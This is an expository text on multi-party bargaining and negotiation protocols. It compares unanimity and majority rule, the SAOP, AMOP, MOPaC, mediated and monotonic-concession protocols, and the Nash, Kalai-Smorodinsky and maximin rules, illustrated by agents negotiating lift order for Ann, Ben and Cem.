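A coalition is a group of parties who act together. Under majority rule, any two of Ann, Ben and Cem can impose a division on the third. The core is the set of outcomes that no coalition can replace with something better for all its members.

When three people divide a dollar by majority rule, the core is empty. If Ann and Ben agree to take 50 cents each, Cem can offer Ann 60 cents and keep 40. Ben can then offer Cem 50 cents and keep 50. This can continue indefinitely because in any division at least one person gets something, and the other two could take it and share it between them.

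Under unanimity, no coalition smaller than the whole group can impose a division. If everyone gets nothing without an agreement, the core contains every division that uses up the dollar, because the group can't give one person more without giving another less. The core therefore does little to predict the result under either rule. Baron and Ferejohn's model gives a definite answer because it also specifies who may propose, when, and how much delay reduces the value of a share.

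The lift example in which Ann, Ben and Cem's preferences form a Condorcet cycle also has an empty core, because two of the three would prefer somebody else no matter who is due to go first.

### Bargaining over a Condorcet cycle

Bargaining can sometimes produce an agreement despite a cycle. Suppose that in each round one of the three, chosen at random, proposes who should go first, and the proposal passes if one other person votes for it. Delay doesn't reduce the value of any outcome, but never agreeing is no better for anyone than their worst outcome. Each person values their favourite outcome at 1, their middle one at c and their worst at 0.

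Ann's first choice is for Cem to go first. Ben ranks this last and votes against it, so the decision is up to Cem, who ranks it second and values it at c, where the best outcome is worth 1 and the worst is worth 0. If Cem refuses and the three outcomes are then equally likely, Cem can expect (1 + c + 0)/3, so accepting is better when c is above 0.5. All three are in matching positions, so each proposes their favourite, and they agree in the first round.

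If c is below 0.5, everyone would rather hold out for their favourite. But if they all held out forever, any one of them could do better by proposing their middle outcome, which somebody else likes best and would accept, so there is no equilibrium in stationary strategies. If waiting slightly reduces the agents' payoffs, an equilibrium exists, but the chance of agreement in any one round approaches zero as the reduction does.

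A person's willingness to compromise can be measured by dividing the gap between their best and middle outcomes by the gap between their middle and worst ones. A lower ratio means they are more willing. When delay carries no penalty, a stationary equilibrium exists exactly when the three people's ratios multiply to 1 or less, so one person who is willing to compromise can make up for two who aren't.

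In the original example, each person graded the three conditions at 5, 3 and 1. If these grades measured utility, each ratio would be 2/2 = 1, which is on the boundary. With a middle grade of 4, the three would agree at once, and with a middle grade of 2 they would have no stationary equilibrium. This is only an illustration, because the grades do not measure how people feel about risk.

As one agent's chance of being the proposer approaches certainty, the other agents reject its proposals more and more often, so the expected delay before agreement grows without limit.

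### A good fallback helps under unanimity but can hurt under majority rule

In the models so far, failing to agree is equally bad for everyone. *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values* (Miller, Montero and Vanberg, 2017) changes Baron and Ferejohn's model so that talks may break down after a failed vote, leaving each person with their own fallback.

In one example, Ann and Ben get nothing if the talks end without an agreement, Cem gets 50 cents, and each failed vote has a one in three chance of ending the talks. If all three must consent, each person can expect their no-agreement amount plus an equal share of the 50 cents that an agreement adds. This gives Ann and Ben about 17 cents each and Cem about 67 cents.

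Under majority rule, Ann and Ben will each vote yes for 25 cents, but Cem wants 33. Ann and Ben therefore choose each other as partners and can now expect 37.5 cents each. Cem can expect only 25, half of what Cem would get if the talks broke down.

Miller and colleagues prove that under any rule short of unanimity, if the group agrees immediately, the person with the best fallback never has the highest expected payoff. A majority can even pass a proposal that leaves everyone, including those who vote for it, worse off than if the talks had failed. They may vote for it because they fear that the next proposal will leave them out.

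The researchers tested the theory with 240 students in Bilbao, who divided 100 tokens in groups of three for real money. When everyone had a fallback of 20 tokens, 46% of first proposals passed under unanimity and 77% under majority rule. The results with unequal fallbacks were:

| Fallbacks | Rule | First proposals that passed | Average payoffs, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 20, 40 | Unanimity | 30% | 12.5, 27.0, 44.2 |
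| 0, 20, 40 | Majority | 78% | 32.5, 32.4, 30.4 |
| 0, 0, 60 | Unanimity | 38% | 12.3, 12.3, 58.7 |
| 0, 0, 60 | Majority | 79% | 33.1, 33.1, 28.5 |

The student with the best fallback earned the most under unanimity, as predicted. Under majority rule, proposers who wanted only one partner usually chose the responder with the lower fallback. This put the responder with the higher fallback at a disadvantage, but the effect was smaller than the theory predicted and statistically significant only for a fallback of 60.

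Unanimity produced much less equal payoffs than majority rule in this experiment, although people may consider it fairer. It protected some students' starting advantage. It also wasted more, as groups with unequal fallbacks earned about 84 tokens in total under unanimity and 95 under majority rule.

Many of the failures came from people refusing offers that they should accept according to the theory. When agreement had to be unanimous and everyone had the same fallback, a split of 34, 33 and 33 passed 85% of the time, but a split of 36, 32 and 32 passed only 57% of the time. Software agents need not be so sensitive to small inequalities. The students were also dividing money, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about ethical disputes.

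### Unanimity or majority for ethical disputes

Unanimity is attractive mainly because no agent has to accept an outcome its user thinks is wrong. But if the agents don't agree, the default takes effect, and some users may think the default is wrong too.

The default can determine the outcome. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cem have the original cyclic preferences, and Cem will go first if they fail to agree. That is Ann's favourite outcome, so her agent rejects any change. If the default is that Ann goes first, Ben's agent does the same, and if it is that Ben goes first, Cem's does. In a cycle like this, unanimity always leaves the default in place, so whoever chose the default has effectively made the decision.

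Even without a cycle, a user who likes the default can block every alternative. Under first-come-first-served, that user is often whoever arrived first, unless they believe somebody else has a stronger claim. Miller and colleagues suggest that requiring unanimity may also encourage people to act tougher than they are. In an ethical dispute, a user could do this by presenting a mild preference as an absolute conviction.

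Majority rule prevents one person from blocking the rest, but it overrules the minority. It gives a deep conviction no more weight than a slight preference. Someone with unusual beliefs might lose every vote in a building they use every day, though each loss is small. Because a proposer needs only some of the votes, the proposal may put most of the burden on the people whose votes aren't needed.

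A user with a protected value may prefer their agent to vote no and be outvoted rather than give in to save the negotiation.

Majority rule seems better for a queue at a lift. Somebody has to go first, those who lose the vote usually have only a short wait, and a veto would often just protect whoever arrived first. The case for unanimity is stronger when a decision could seriously or permanently harm one of the parties, provided the default is safe for everyone.

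A designer can also let a majority decide most matters but give each user a veto over a few, such as whether to disclose an illness. Similarly, under United States bankruptcy law, a qualified majority of creditors can approve a plan to reorganise a company, but the plan must also meet other legal conditions. Miller and colleagues think these conditions may help prevent the harmful agreements that their model predicts under simple voting rules.

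## Protocols for three or more agents

With two agents, a single acceptance ends the negotiation. A protocol for a larger group must specify how many acceptances an offer needs, whether an acceptance still counts after an agent makes a new offer, and whether one agent can leave without ending the talks for the rest.

A group protocol can also reach deals that no two agents would make. *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (Endriss, 2006) describes three agents in a circle, each holding one item. Each agent likes its left neighbour's item best, its own second and its right neighbour's least. No two agents will swap, because one of them would get its least favourite item. But if all three pass their items to the right, each gets its favourite.

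According to Mohammad, who works at the technology company NEC, researchers have mostly either extended the alternating offers protocol or added a mediator. The first approach leaves the hard decisions to each agent's strategy, and the second requires every agent to trust the mediator.

### An example with six possible orders

Suppose Ann is injured, Ben is elderly and Cem is late, as before, but their agents now negotiate over the whole order in which they use the lift. CAB means that Cem goes first, then Ann, then Ben. The three users have new ethical preferences, which give each order a utility out of 10:

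| Order | Ann | Ben | Cem |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| ACB | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| BAC | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| BCA | 2 | forbidden | 7 |
| CAB | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| CBA | 6 | forbidden | 10 |

Ben believes that an injured person should never have to go last, which rules out BCA and CBA. If the agents fail to agree, a porter decides after a delay, and each user values that outcome at 3. Only ACB and CAB are better than this for all three users.

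In the first two protocols below, the agents all use the same strategy. Each agent has a target utility for its user of 9 in the first round, then 7, 5 and 4. It accepts any order that meets its target. Otherwise, it offers the order with the lowest utility for its user that still meets the target. "Ann" also means Ann's agent, and likewise for the others.

### Stacked alternating offers

Aydoğan and colleagues proposed two ways to extend alternating offers to a group. The simpler one, the Stacked Alternating Offers Protocol (SAOP), has become the most widely used protocol for multilateral negotiation. Agents take turns in a fixed order, and each can accept the latest offer, replace it with a new one, or walk away, which ends the negotiation for everyone. An offer becomes the agreement when all the other agents have accepted it in succession.

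| Round | Ann | Ben | Cem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | offers CAB | offers ABC | offers CBA |
| 2 | offers ACB | accepts | offers BCA |
| 3 | offers ABC | accepts | offers ACB |
| 4 | accepts | accepts | |

The agents settle on ACB after 11 actions. Ann had already offered it in round 2 and Ben had accepted, but Cem's target was still 7. Cem's new offer cancelled Ben's acceptance.

Every agent sees every action, but an agent responds only to the latest offer. For example, Cem never responds to Ann's first offer, because Ben replaces it before Cem's turn. Festen notes that this makes positions in the turn order unequal. The first agent has more initiative and can steer the talks, while the last has more information. Any agent can block an agreement by continuing to make new offers or by walking away.

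### Alternating multiple offers

In the second extension, the Alternating Multiple Offers Protocol (AMOP), every agent makes a bid without replacing earlier ones, and then all the agents vote on each bid in turn. The first bid that everyone accepts becomes the agreement. If there is no such bid, a new round begins.

With the same targets, the agents agree on ACB in the third round:

| Bid in round 3 | Ann's vote | Ben's vote | Cem's vote |
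|---|---|---|---|
| ABC, from Ann | accept | accept | reject |
| ACB, from Ben | accept | accept | accept |
| ACB, from Cem | no vote needed | | |

This takes one round fewer than SAOP but 33 actions instead of 11. The extra actions let each agent learn what all the others think of every bid. The agents cannot walk away, but any one of them can block an agreement by voting against everything until the deadline.

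The order of bids and votes still matters. If everyone would accept either of two bids, the one that comes up first wins. The agents also vote one after another, so later voters know how earlier ones voted. Festen would prefer something closer to a sealed ballot, with all the votes revealed together.

### Partial consensus

SAOP and AMOP both require unanimity. Murukannaiah and Jonker (2022) point out that a meeting can often go ahead without everybody, and that a few parties can form a government without the rest. Their Multiple Offers Protocol for Multilateral Negotiations with Partial Consensus (MOPaC) lets part of a group make a deal.

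Each agent has a whole number called its power, and the designer sets the minimum total power that a deal needs. A round has three phases:

1. Each agent makes a bid.
2. Each agent votes on every bid. When it accepts one, it also states the smallest and largest total power of the group it is willing to join.
3. All the agents see the votes and then vote again. An agent may now accept a bid that it rejected before, but it cannot reject one that it accepted.

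A group can make a deal if all its members accept the same bid and the group's total power is within the limits each member set. The group with the most power wins, and a random draw settles ties. The negotiation can end there, as it might for a meeting, or the remaining agents can form their own groups, as friends might when they split up to rent several flats.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cem each have a power of 1 and a deal needs 2. In round 2, Ann and Ben both bid ACB and accept it, while Cem rejects it. The bid would fail under AMOP, but under this protocol Ann and Ben can make a deal without Cem, and Cem learns this before the final vote. Cem can then accept ACB and get 5, or stay out and get 3. The chance to join puts pressure on Cem to concede earlier than planned.

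With these settings, no single agent can block a deal. Ann can set her minimum to 3 so that she only joins deals all three agents accept, but she cannot stop Ben and Cem from making a deal without her.

The formal rules let an agent raise its minimum in the final vote, so Ann could accept ACB with a minimum of 2, then raise it to 3 and in effect withdraw if Cem stays out. *MOPaC* (Murukannaiah, Jonker and Pasman, 2021) describes a version for the GeniusWeb negotiation platform that closes this loophole by requiring the second vote to accept at least as much as the first. In this version, an agent can also walk away while the others continue, though its earlier votes still bind it.

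Partial consensus suits decisions that people can opt out of. For example, two people can arrange a meeting without a third. It is unclear what a partial agreement means at a lift, because Ann and Ben cannot decide when Cem may enter unless Cem's robot obeys a deal that it did not accept. When people cannot opt out, partial consensus amounts to majority rule.

### A mediator and a single text

In mediated single-text negotiation, a mediator proposes a complete agreement and the agents vote on it instead of making offers themselves. The mediator then changes one detail and asks them to vote again. If they all accept the new version, it becomes the current text. Otherwise the mediator tries another change to the old one. Diplomats and other human negotiators used the method before Klein, Faratin and colleagues (2003) adapted it for software in *Negotiating Complex Contracts*.

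In the lift example, the mediator could change the text by swapping two adjacent items in the order. Suppose its first draft is CAB, which all three accept because they prefer it to no agreement. It then proposes ACB, but Ann and Cem reject this because they prefer CAB. If the first draft had been ACB, Ben would have rejected a change to CAB, so the random first draft determines the outcome.

Klein and colleagues compared hill-climbers, which accept only improvements, with annealers, which sometimes accept a worse text early on because it may lead to a better one later. An annealer accepts a loss of utility L with probability e^(−L/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls over time. When T is 4, Ann would accept the change from CAB to ACB with probability 0.61 and Cem with probability 0.47, so the change would go through 29% of the time.

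The researchers tested both types on contracts with 100 optional clauses, in which the value of one clause depended on which others were present. Each negotiation had two agents:

| Agents | Combined utility, as a share of the best possible | Each agent's utility, as a share of its own best |
|---|---|---|
| Two hill-climbers | 86% | 0.73 and 0.74 |
| Two annealers | 98% | 0.84 and 0.84 |
| One of each | 86% | 0.99 for the hill-climber, 0.51 for the annealer |

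Both users do better if they both choose annealers than if they both choose hill-climbers, but each does better by choosing a hill-climber, whatever the other chooses. Klein and colleagues avoided this dilemma by having the mediator accept some texts that agents had rejected. The agents also marked each vote as strong or weak, so that one agent's strong acceptance could override the other's weak rejection. This raised the combined utility to about 99% of the best possible.

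However, an agent could now gain by marking all of its votes as strong. An agent that exaggerated in this way got 0.93, and its honest opponent got 0.66. To prevent this, the researchers counted the texts each agent got accepted over the other's objection and limited the difference between the two counts. With a maximum difference of three, the honest agent got 0.81 and the exaggerating agent got 0.78.

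Klein and colleagues note that any number of agents can vote on a text. The limit on overrides is harder to extend, because with three agents, two may override one, and the mediator would have to decide how to count that override for each agent.

Annealing is also slow, taking about 800 proposals to settle, compared with about 100 for hill-climbers. Aydoğan and colleagues tried to speed up mediation by having each agent say whether each proposal was better than, worse than or the same as the previous one. The mediator uses the answers to estimate what each agent prefers on each issue. It then builds proposals that maximise the product of the estimated utilities, and the agents vote on them.

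In tests with 3,072 possible outcomes, this method finished in about 30 rounds. On average, it did better than hill-climbers and annealers when the limit was 50 rounds, but annealers did better with 500. It assumes that an agent's preference on one issue does not depend on the other issues.

Agents that negotiate through a mediator can keep their votes secret from each other, but the mediator learns a great deal. Each agent can veto any change to the text if the mediator requires every agent's vote, but no agent has a veto if the mediator sometimes overrides rejections.

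Lopez-Carmona, Marsa-Maestre and Klein (2011), in *Consensus Policy Based Multi-Agent Negotiation*, make this choice explicit. Their mediator proposes several variations on a text at once, and each agent privately scores them from 0 to 1. The mediator sorts the scores for each variation from highest to lowest and weights them by rank. If all the weight is on the lowest score, the least satisfied agent determines the result. If the lowest score has no weight, it is enough to satisfy most of the agents.

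### Monotonic concession

Endriss studied a protocol in which all the agents make proposals at the same time. In each later round, each agent either concedes or repeats its last proposal. The agents reach agreement when one of them makes a proposal that every other agent likes at least as much as its own current one. If nobody concedes in a round, the negotiation fails.

With two agents, a concession is a proposal that the other side likes better. With three, a proposal may be better for one opponent and worse for the other, so Endriss considers seven definitions:

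| Type of concession | The new proposal must | Does the negotiation always end? | Can some agent always concede until they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | be better for every other agent | yes | no |
| Weak | be better for at least one other agent | no | yes |
| Pareto | be better for at least one other agent and worse for none | yes | unknown |
| Utilitarian | raise the sum of the others' utilities | yes | yes |
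| Egalitarian | raise the lowest utility among the others | yes | no |
| Nash | raise the product of the others' utilities | yes | only if no agreement has a utility of zero |
| Egocentric | be worse for the agent that makes it | yes | yes |

Negotiation with weak concessions may never end because an agent can alternate between two proposals, with each switch pleasing a different opponent. Endriss claimed in the 2006 paper that agents could also get stuck with Pareto concessions, but later withdrew the proof in *Errata* and called the question open.

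Suppose Ann, Ben and Cem make egocentric concessions, each moving one step down its user's ranking in every round.

| Round | Ann proposes | Ben proposes | Cem proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CAB | ABC | CBA |
| 2 | ACB | BAC | CAB |
| 3 | CBA | ACB | BCA |
| 4 | ABC | CAB | ACB |

In round 4, Ann and Cem like Ben's proposal at least as much as their own, and Ann and Ben like Cem's at least as much as their own, so both proposals qualify. In the two-agent version, a coin toss settles such ties.

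The rules are hard to enforce because the agents reveal only their proposals. With two agents, each can check the other's concessions against its own preferences. In a larger group, no agent can check a utilitarian, egalitarian or Nash concession without knowing several agents' utilities, and only the agent making an egocentric concession can check it. The other agents can check a strong concession individually, and a weak or Pareto concession if they tell each other whether they gained. Pareto concessions are therefore the only type that can be checked and might also ensure that negotiations always end and never get stuck.

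As with SAOP and AMOP, any agent can block an agreement, here by refusing to move from the proposal it likes best.

### How messages grow with the group

The protocols differ in how many actions a full round takes when there are n agents:

| Protocol | Actions in a full round | 3 agents | 10 agents | 20 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAOP | n offers or acceptances | 3 | 10 | 20 |
| Monotonic concession | n proposals | 3 | 10 | 20 |
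| Mediated single text | 1 proposal and n votes | 4 | 11 | 21 |
| AMOP | n bids and n² votes | 12 | 110 | 420 |
| MOPaC | n bids and 2n² votes | 21 | 210 | 820 |

In MOPaC, an agent can send all its votes for a phase in one message, which reduces the number of messages to 3n for n agents, or 60 for 20 agents. In AMOP, 20 agents send 7,980 messages per round if each action has to go separately to every other agent.

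In each round, AMOP puts n bids to a vote and a mediator puts only one, but both need n + 1 actions per proposal tested. SAOP usually needs fewer, because a single agent can replace an unpopular offer without waiting for the rest to respond.

MOPaC also needs much more computation as the number of agents grows. To find the groups that can make a deal, Murukannaiah and Jonker check every possible group of two or more agents for each bid. Among n agents there are 2ⁿ − n − 1 such groups, which is 4 for three agents, 1,013 for ten and 1,048,555 for twenty. They consider the method practical for up to about ten agents.

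If every agent has a power of 1, a much faster method is to count, for each group size k, the agents that accept the bid and are willing to join a group of k. If there are at least k such agents, any k of them can make a deal. With twenty agents, this takes only 19 counts per bid.

### Tests of the two alternating protocols

Aydoğan and colleagues compared SAOP and AMOP in 10 scenarios, each with three parties and between 216 and 2,304 possible outcomes. Five scenarios were cooperative, and the other five were competitive, which meant fewer outcomes suited everyone. All the agents used the Conceder strategy and had three minutes to agree. They ran 600 negotiations with each protocol.

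SAOP produced a higher total utility in every scenario. Averaged over each set of five, the results were:

| Scenarios | Sum of the three utilities, SAOP | Sum, AMOP | Product of the three utilities, SAOP | Product, AMOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 2.67 | 2.43 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Competitive | 2.04 | 1.91 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

The time limit makes these results hard to interpret. Voting in AMOP takes time, so the agents completed about 3,000 rounds with it, compared with 15,000 with SAOP. The agents lowered their targets as time passed, so at any given target they had about a fifth as many rounds under AMOP to find an offer that suited everyone. Aydoğan and colleagues suggested this as a possible reason for the difference and planned to repeat the test with a fixed number of rounds.

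Festen later ran 999 negotiations per protocol, again with a three-minute limit but with three of the best agents from an international competition. There were 655,360 possible outcomes, and the value of one issue could depend on another. This time AMOP's agreements came 1% to 3% closer than SAOP's to the best possible result on each of three measures: the sum of the three agents' utilities, their product and the lowest of the three. AMOP did better even though it handled 43 offers per second against SAOP's 141, and even though the agents' designers had written them for SAOP.

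Neither protocol is clearly better on this evidence. The advantage of SAOP was larger, but it appeared with one simple, time-sensitive strategy. A queue of three people has only six possible orders, so speed in searching thousands of outcomes matters little there. Robots that communicate over a wireless network may benefit more from exchanging fewer messages.

### Matching the least generous opponent

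A protocol still leaves each agent to decide when to concede. In October 2025, Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues extended MiCRO, a two-party strategy, to larger groups. A MiCRO agent makes a new offer only if its opponent has made at least as many different offers as it has. With several opponents, the agent could compare itself with the most generous one, the average, or the least generous.

Matching the most generous opponent is easy to exploit. Suppose Ann and Ben both do this while Cem repeats one offer. Ann and Ben keep conceding in response to each other until one of them offers something that suits Cem very well and themselves badly. Matching the average can fail in a similar way. If they match the least generous opponent instead, they stop soon after Cem does, so Cem gains nothing by holding out.

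This rule can produce a deadlock even among agents that are all willing to concede:

1. Ann and Cem have each made two different offers and Ben has made one. Ann is ahead of Ben, so she repeats an old offer.
2. Ben is ready to make a new offer, but he likes Ann's better and accepts it.
3. Cem rejects it. Cem is also ahead of Ben, and so repeats an old offer too.

Nobody has made a new offer, so the same thing can happen in every round. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues solved this problem by counting an agent's first acceptance of an offer as a concession equal to proposing it. Ben's acceptance then brings him level with the others, and they can make new offers again.

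The researchers tested this version with SAOP against three past competition winners. They used 10 scenarios and every combination of three agents, including several copies of the same one. Utilities are out of 100:

| Strategy | Mean utility | Mean utility when agents agreed | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiCRO | 81.40 | 87.53 | 92.62% |
| AgreeableAgent2018 | 80.46 | 81.70 | 98.33% |
| PonPoko | 79.59 | 88.07 | 89.64% |
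| Atlas3 | 75.84 | 76.51 | 99.00% |

MiCRO came first without modelling its opponents, although its lead over AgreeableAgent2018 is small and may be due to chance. Its negotiations also ended without agreement more than four times as often as AgreeableAgent2018's. The mean utility already includes what the agents lose when they fail to agree, but in an ethical dispute a failure also means that the default takes effect.

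The researchers then asked which of the four strategies a user should choose, given the other two users' choices. If both others use MiCRO, the best choice is MiCRO. Likewise, if both others use PonPoko, the best choice is PonPoko, but users average only 74.6 each when all three use it, compared with 83.7 when all three use MiCRO. A group could therefore keep using PonPoko, the tougher strategy, even though everyone would be better off if all three switched to MiCRO. This analysis covers only these four strategies, and a new one might do better against MiCRO.

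MiCRO uses only rankings, which suits ethical preferences, but it cannot distinguish a stubborn opponent from one with few acceptable options. Suppose Ben believes that an injured person must always go first, so he accepts only ABC and ACB. All three users would still prefer ACB to no agreement. With MiCRO, however, Ben runs out of new offers after two, and Ann and Cem stop after three because Ben seems to be refusing to concede. Cem's third offer is BCA, worth 7, so Cem never gets as far as accepting ACB, worth 5, and the negotiation fails.

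### Prohibitions and bystanders

With SAOP, AMOP and monotonic concession, Ben's agent can uphold his original prohibition by never proposing or accepting an order that puts Ann last. The protocols don't let it explain why, so Cem may keep proposing such orders, and the proposals themselves could offend Ben. The veto also covers only what Ben agrees to, so the porter may still put Ann last if the negotiation fails.

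The agents could remove forbidden orders from the list before negotiating. This would save time and avoid offensive offers, but it would reveal Ben's conviction to everyone. It would also let any user remove an order they simply dislike by calling it forbidden.

MOPaC keeps Ben out of a forbidden agreement but does not prevent the others from making one. If a deal needs only two of the three, Ann and Cem can agree on CBA, which they value at 6 and 10 respectively. This protection may satisfy a user who mainly objects to being responsible for a wrong, but not one who wants to stop it.

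Mediation needs more care because it can produce an order that a user forbids. An annealer that gives a forbidden order a low utility will occasionally accept it, and a mediator that overrides rejections can impose it. Agents also cannot express a prohibition by answering "better", "worse" or "same". Aydoğan and colleagues tested a version of their protocol that has no final vote, where the outcome is the latest proposal that no agent called worse than the one before. If two forbidden proposals come in a row and Ben's agent calls them the same, the second could become the outcome.

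None of the protocols gives people outside the negotiation a say. Suppose Ella, a nurse who always takes the stairs, believes that an elderly person should never go last. A designer could add an agent for her, but under SAOP, AMOP or monotonic concession it would have the same veto as the others. The only two orders acceptable to Ann, Ben and Cem both put Ben last, so Ella's agent could block any agreement among the people waiting.

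A mediator that ignores the lowest score would avoid this, but it would ignore Ben's prohibition just as readily, because it weights scores by rank, regardless of whose they are.

MOPaC can treat the two differently, because each agent has its own power. If Ann, Ben and Cem have a power of 3 each, Ella has 1, and a deal needs 9, all three people in the queue must consent and Ella cannot stop them. Her vote can still decide between orders that all three accept. If they accept both ACB and CAB, and Ella supports only one, that order wins with a power of 10 against 9, unless someone has set a maximum below 10.

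## Rules for choosing a compromise

When several outcomes suit everyone, the protocols leave the choice between them to the agents' strategies, the order of turns or chance. A mediator given the users' utilities could instead apply a bargaining rule, which selects one outcome based on the available outcomes and the disagreement point. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, explains that such a rule can be used to predict what bargainers will do or to recommend a settlement, as an arbitrator would. A designer of ethical robots mainly needs a rule for recommending settlements.

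### Four rules and three policies

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cem use the same hospital lift every day, and their agents must choose one of three policies for it: W, X or Y. If they fail to agree, each user gets 0.

A party's gain is its utility from an outcome minus its utility from disagreement. Each rule first removes any outcome that would give somebody a negative gain, and then chooses as follows:

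- The utilitarian sum picks the outcome with the highest total gain.
- The Nash product picks the outcome for which the gains, multiplied together, are highest.
- The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule divides each party's gain by the largest gain that party could get from any remaining outcome. It picks the outcome where the smallest of these shares is highest.
- The maximin or egalitarian rule picks the outcome where the smallest gain is highest.

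| Policy | Ann | Ben | Cem | Sum | Product | Smallest share | Smallest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 10 | 10 | 1 | **21** | 100 | 0.2 | 1 |
| X | 7 | 6 | 4 | 17 | **168** | **0.6** | 4 |
| Y | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 125 | 0.5 | **5** |

The sum picks W. A majority vote would also pick W, since Ann and Ben both like it best. The Nash product and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule pick X, which gives Ann 7/10 of her best possible gain, Ben 6/10 and Cem 4/5. Maximin picks Y.

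Economists usually define the last two rules by exact equality of shares or gains. Xu and Yoshihara (2020), in *Nonconvex Bargaining Problems*, point out that these definitions may not work for a finite list of outcomes. For instance, none of the three policies gives everyone an equal share, so the versions here maximise the smallest share or gain instead.

### Comparing one person's utility with another's

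If all of Cem's numbers are multiplied by ten, W, X and Y are worth 10, 40 and 50 to him. His preferences are the same, because the ranking and the relative sizes of the gaps have not changed. But the sums are now 30, 53 and 60, so the policy with the highest sum changes from W to Y, Cem's favourite. The maximin choice changes from Y to W, because Cem no longer has the smallest gain under any policy except W, where all three gains are equal.

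Maximizing the Nash product still selects X, because all three products are ten times as large. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule still selects X too, because Cem's shares are unchanged.

Somebody therefore has to decide how a point on Ann's scale compares with a point on Cem's before a sum or maximin can be used. Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, studied a family of rules that rely on such comparisons and keep the parties' gains in fixed proportions. The egalitarian rule is the case where the gains are equal.

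Avoiding comparisons also has a drawback. Cem's numbers might be ten times higher because the lift spares him severe pain, while it only saves Ann and Ben a short walk. The Nash product would still pick X. Similarly, *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) notes that a lopsided set of options may mean that one party has a stronger bargaining position, or just that one of two people sharing a cake is hungrier. The Nash product tends to respond more strongly to this kind of advantage than the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule.

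### The default favours whoever likes it

If Cem values no agreement at 3 and the other original numbers stay the same, W is ruled out because it would leave him worse off than no agreement. The Nash product is then 7 × 6 × 1 = 42 for X and 5 × 5 × 2 = 50 for Y, so the choice that maximizes it changes to Y.

| Rule | Original numbers | Cem's numbers multiplied by ten | Cem's disagreement value raised to 3 |
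|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | W | W | X |
| Sum | W | Y | X |
| Nash product | X | X | Y |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | X | X | Y |
| Maximin | Y | W | Y |

A better fallback helps Cem under the sum only by ruling out W. Under the Nash product, it also makes his gain from X small compared with his gain from Y.

Some economists consider this desirable. *Disagreement point axioms and the egalitarian bargaining solution* (2011) uses an axiom that requires a party's payoff to rise whenever its disagreement payoff does. The axiom seems reasonable for the plumber, who has another job to go to. It is harder to defend in an ethical dispute, where the designer chose the default and Cem has only agreed with it.

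There is no obviously neutral default. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, list several candidates for a related problem. Applied to the lift policies, they give these results:

| Default | Value to Ann, Ben and Cem | Policy the Nash product picks |
|---|---|---|
| An outside default worth nothing to anyone | 0, 0, 0 | X |
| Each user's worst result among the three policies | 5, 5, 1 | X |
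| A lottery in which each user's favourite has a one in three chance | 8.3, 8.3, 2.3 | none, so the lottery stands |

The second default is a baseline for measuring gains, not something that would actually happen, and it changes whenever somebody adds a bad option to the list. The lottery treats the users equally, but W has a two in three chance because two of them favour it. With the lottery as the default, Ann and Ben would refuse X and Y, and Cem would refuse W.

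### Lotteries and taking turns

The agents could also agree to draw lots between the policies. An even chance of W or Y is worth an average of 7.5 to Ann, 7.5 to Ben and 3 to Cem. Standard bargaining theory allows such agreements, and Kıbrıs gives the example of a couple who toss a coin to decide between the park and the cinema.

With lotteries, the sum still picks W and maximin still picks Y, but the other two rules change:

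| Rule | Lottery | Average value to Ann, Ben and Cem |
|---|---|---|
| Nash product | 28% W, 72% X | 7.8, 7.1, 3.2 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 38% W, 62% Y | 6.9, 6.9, 3.5 |

The Kalai-Smorodinsky lottery gives each person 69% of their best possible gain when averaged over the possible draws, but after the actual draw Cem has either 1 or 5.

If the same people meet often, they can take turns instead. Using W one day in four and X on the other days gives averages of 7.75, 7 and 3.25, close to the Nash lottery. The robots must record past turns, and the method works only if the disputes are similar in importance. For example, a patient who has an emergency on somebody else's day should not have to wait. Strangers at an airport may never meet again, so a lottery is the nearest substitute.

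Lotteries also bring in attitudes to risk. Kıbrıs describes the European Union and a candidate country negotiating a tariff between 0 and 1, which the candidate wants high and the Union wants low. If both are risk-neutral, with utilities t and 1 − t, the Nash product gives a tariff of 1/2. If the candidate is risk-averse, with utility √t, the tariff falls to 1/3. In general, the Nash product gives a party more when its opponent is more risk-averse. A more risk-averse user would therefore get a worse settlement, even if the negotiation involves no actual lottery.

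The rules also differ in how they treat people who agree. Suppose Ann and Ben want a robot to go to the pharmacy first, and Cem wants it to go to the gate first. Each values their own choice at 1 and the other at 0. Maximizing the sum of their values sends the robot to the pharmacy first. Maximin and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule give each destination an equal chance of being first. The Nash product gives the pharmacy a two in three chance, because if p is the pharmacy's chance, p × p × (1 − p) is highest when p is 2/3.

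*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) objects to choosing between opinions with a fair coin, because two people with the same wish get no more influence than one. But giving each opinion an equal chance protects a lone dissenter. The paper also notes that the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule can be unstable when one party contributes little, because the others could do better by making a deal without that party. People waiting for the same lift, however, can't easily make a separate deal.

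### The axioms and what breaks with three parties

Nash supported his rule with four axioms, or properties that a rule should have:

1. Pareto optimality: the chosen outcome is always Pareto optimal.
2. Symmetry: if the parties are in exactly matching positions, they get equal gains.
3. Scale invariance: changing the units or the zero point of one party's utilities does not affect the outcome.
4. Contraction independence: removing outcomes that the rule did not choose does not affect the outcome.

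The Nash product is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms, as long as lotteries are available. The proof works for any number of parties n. The utilities can be rescaled so that the Nash outcome gives everyone a gain of 1. No available lottery can then have gains that total more than n, because shifting slightly towards it would raise the product. A larger problem that allows every combination of gains totalling at most n is symmetric, so by the first two axioms everyone gets 1. The real problem has fewer outcomes but still includes this one, so by the fourth axiom the answer is the same.

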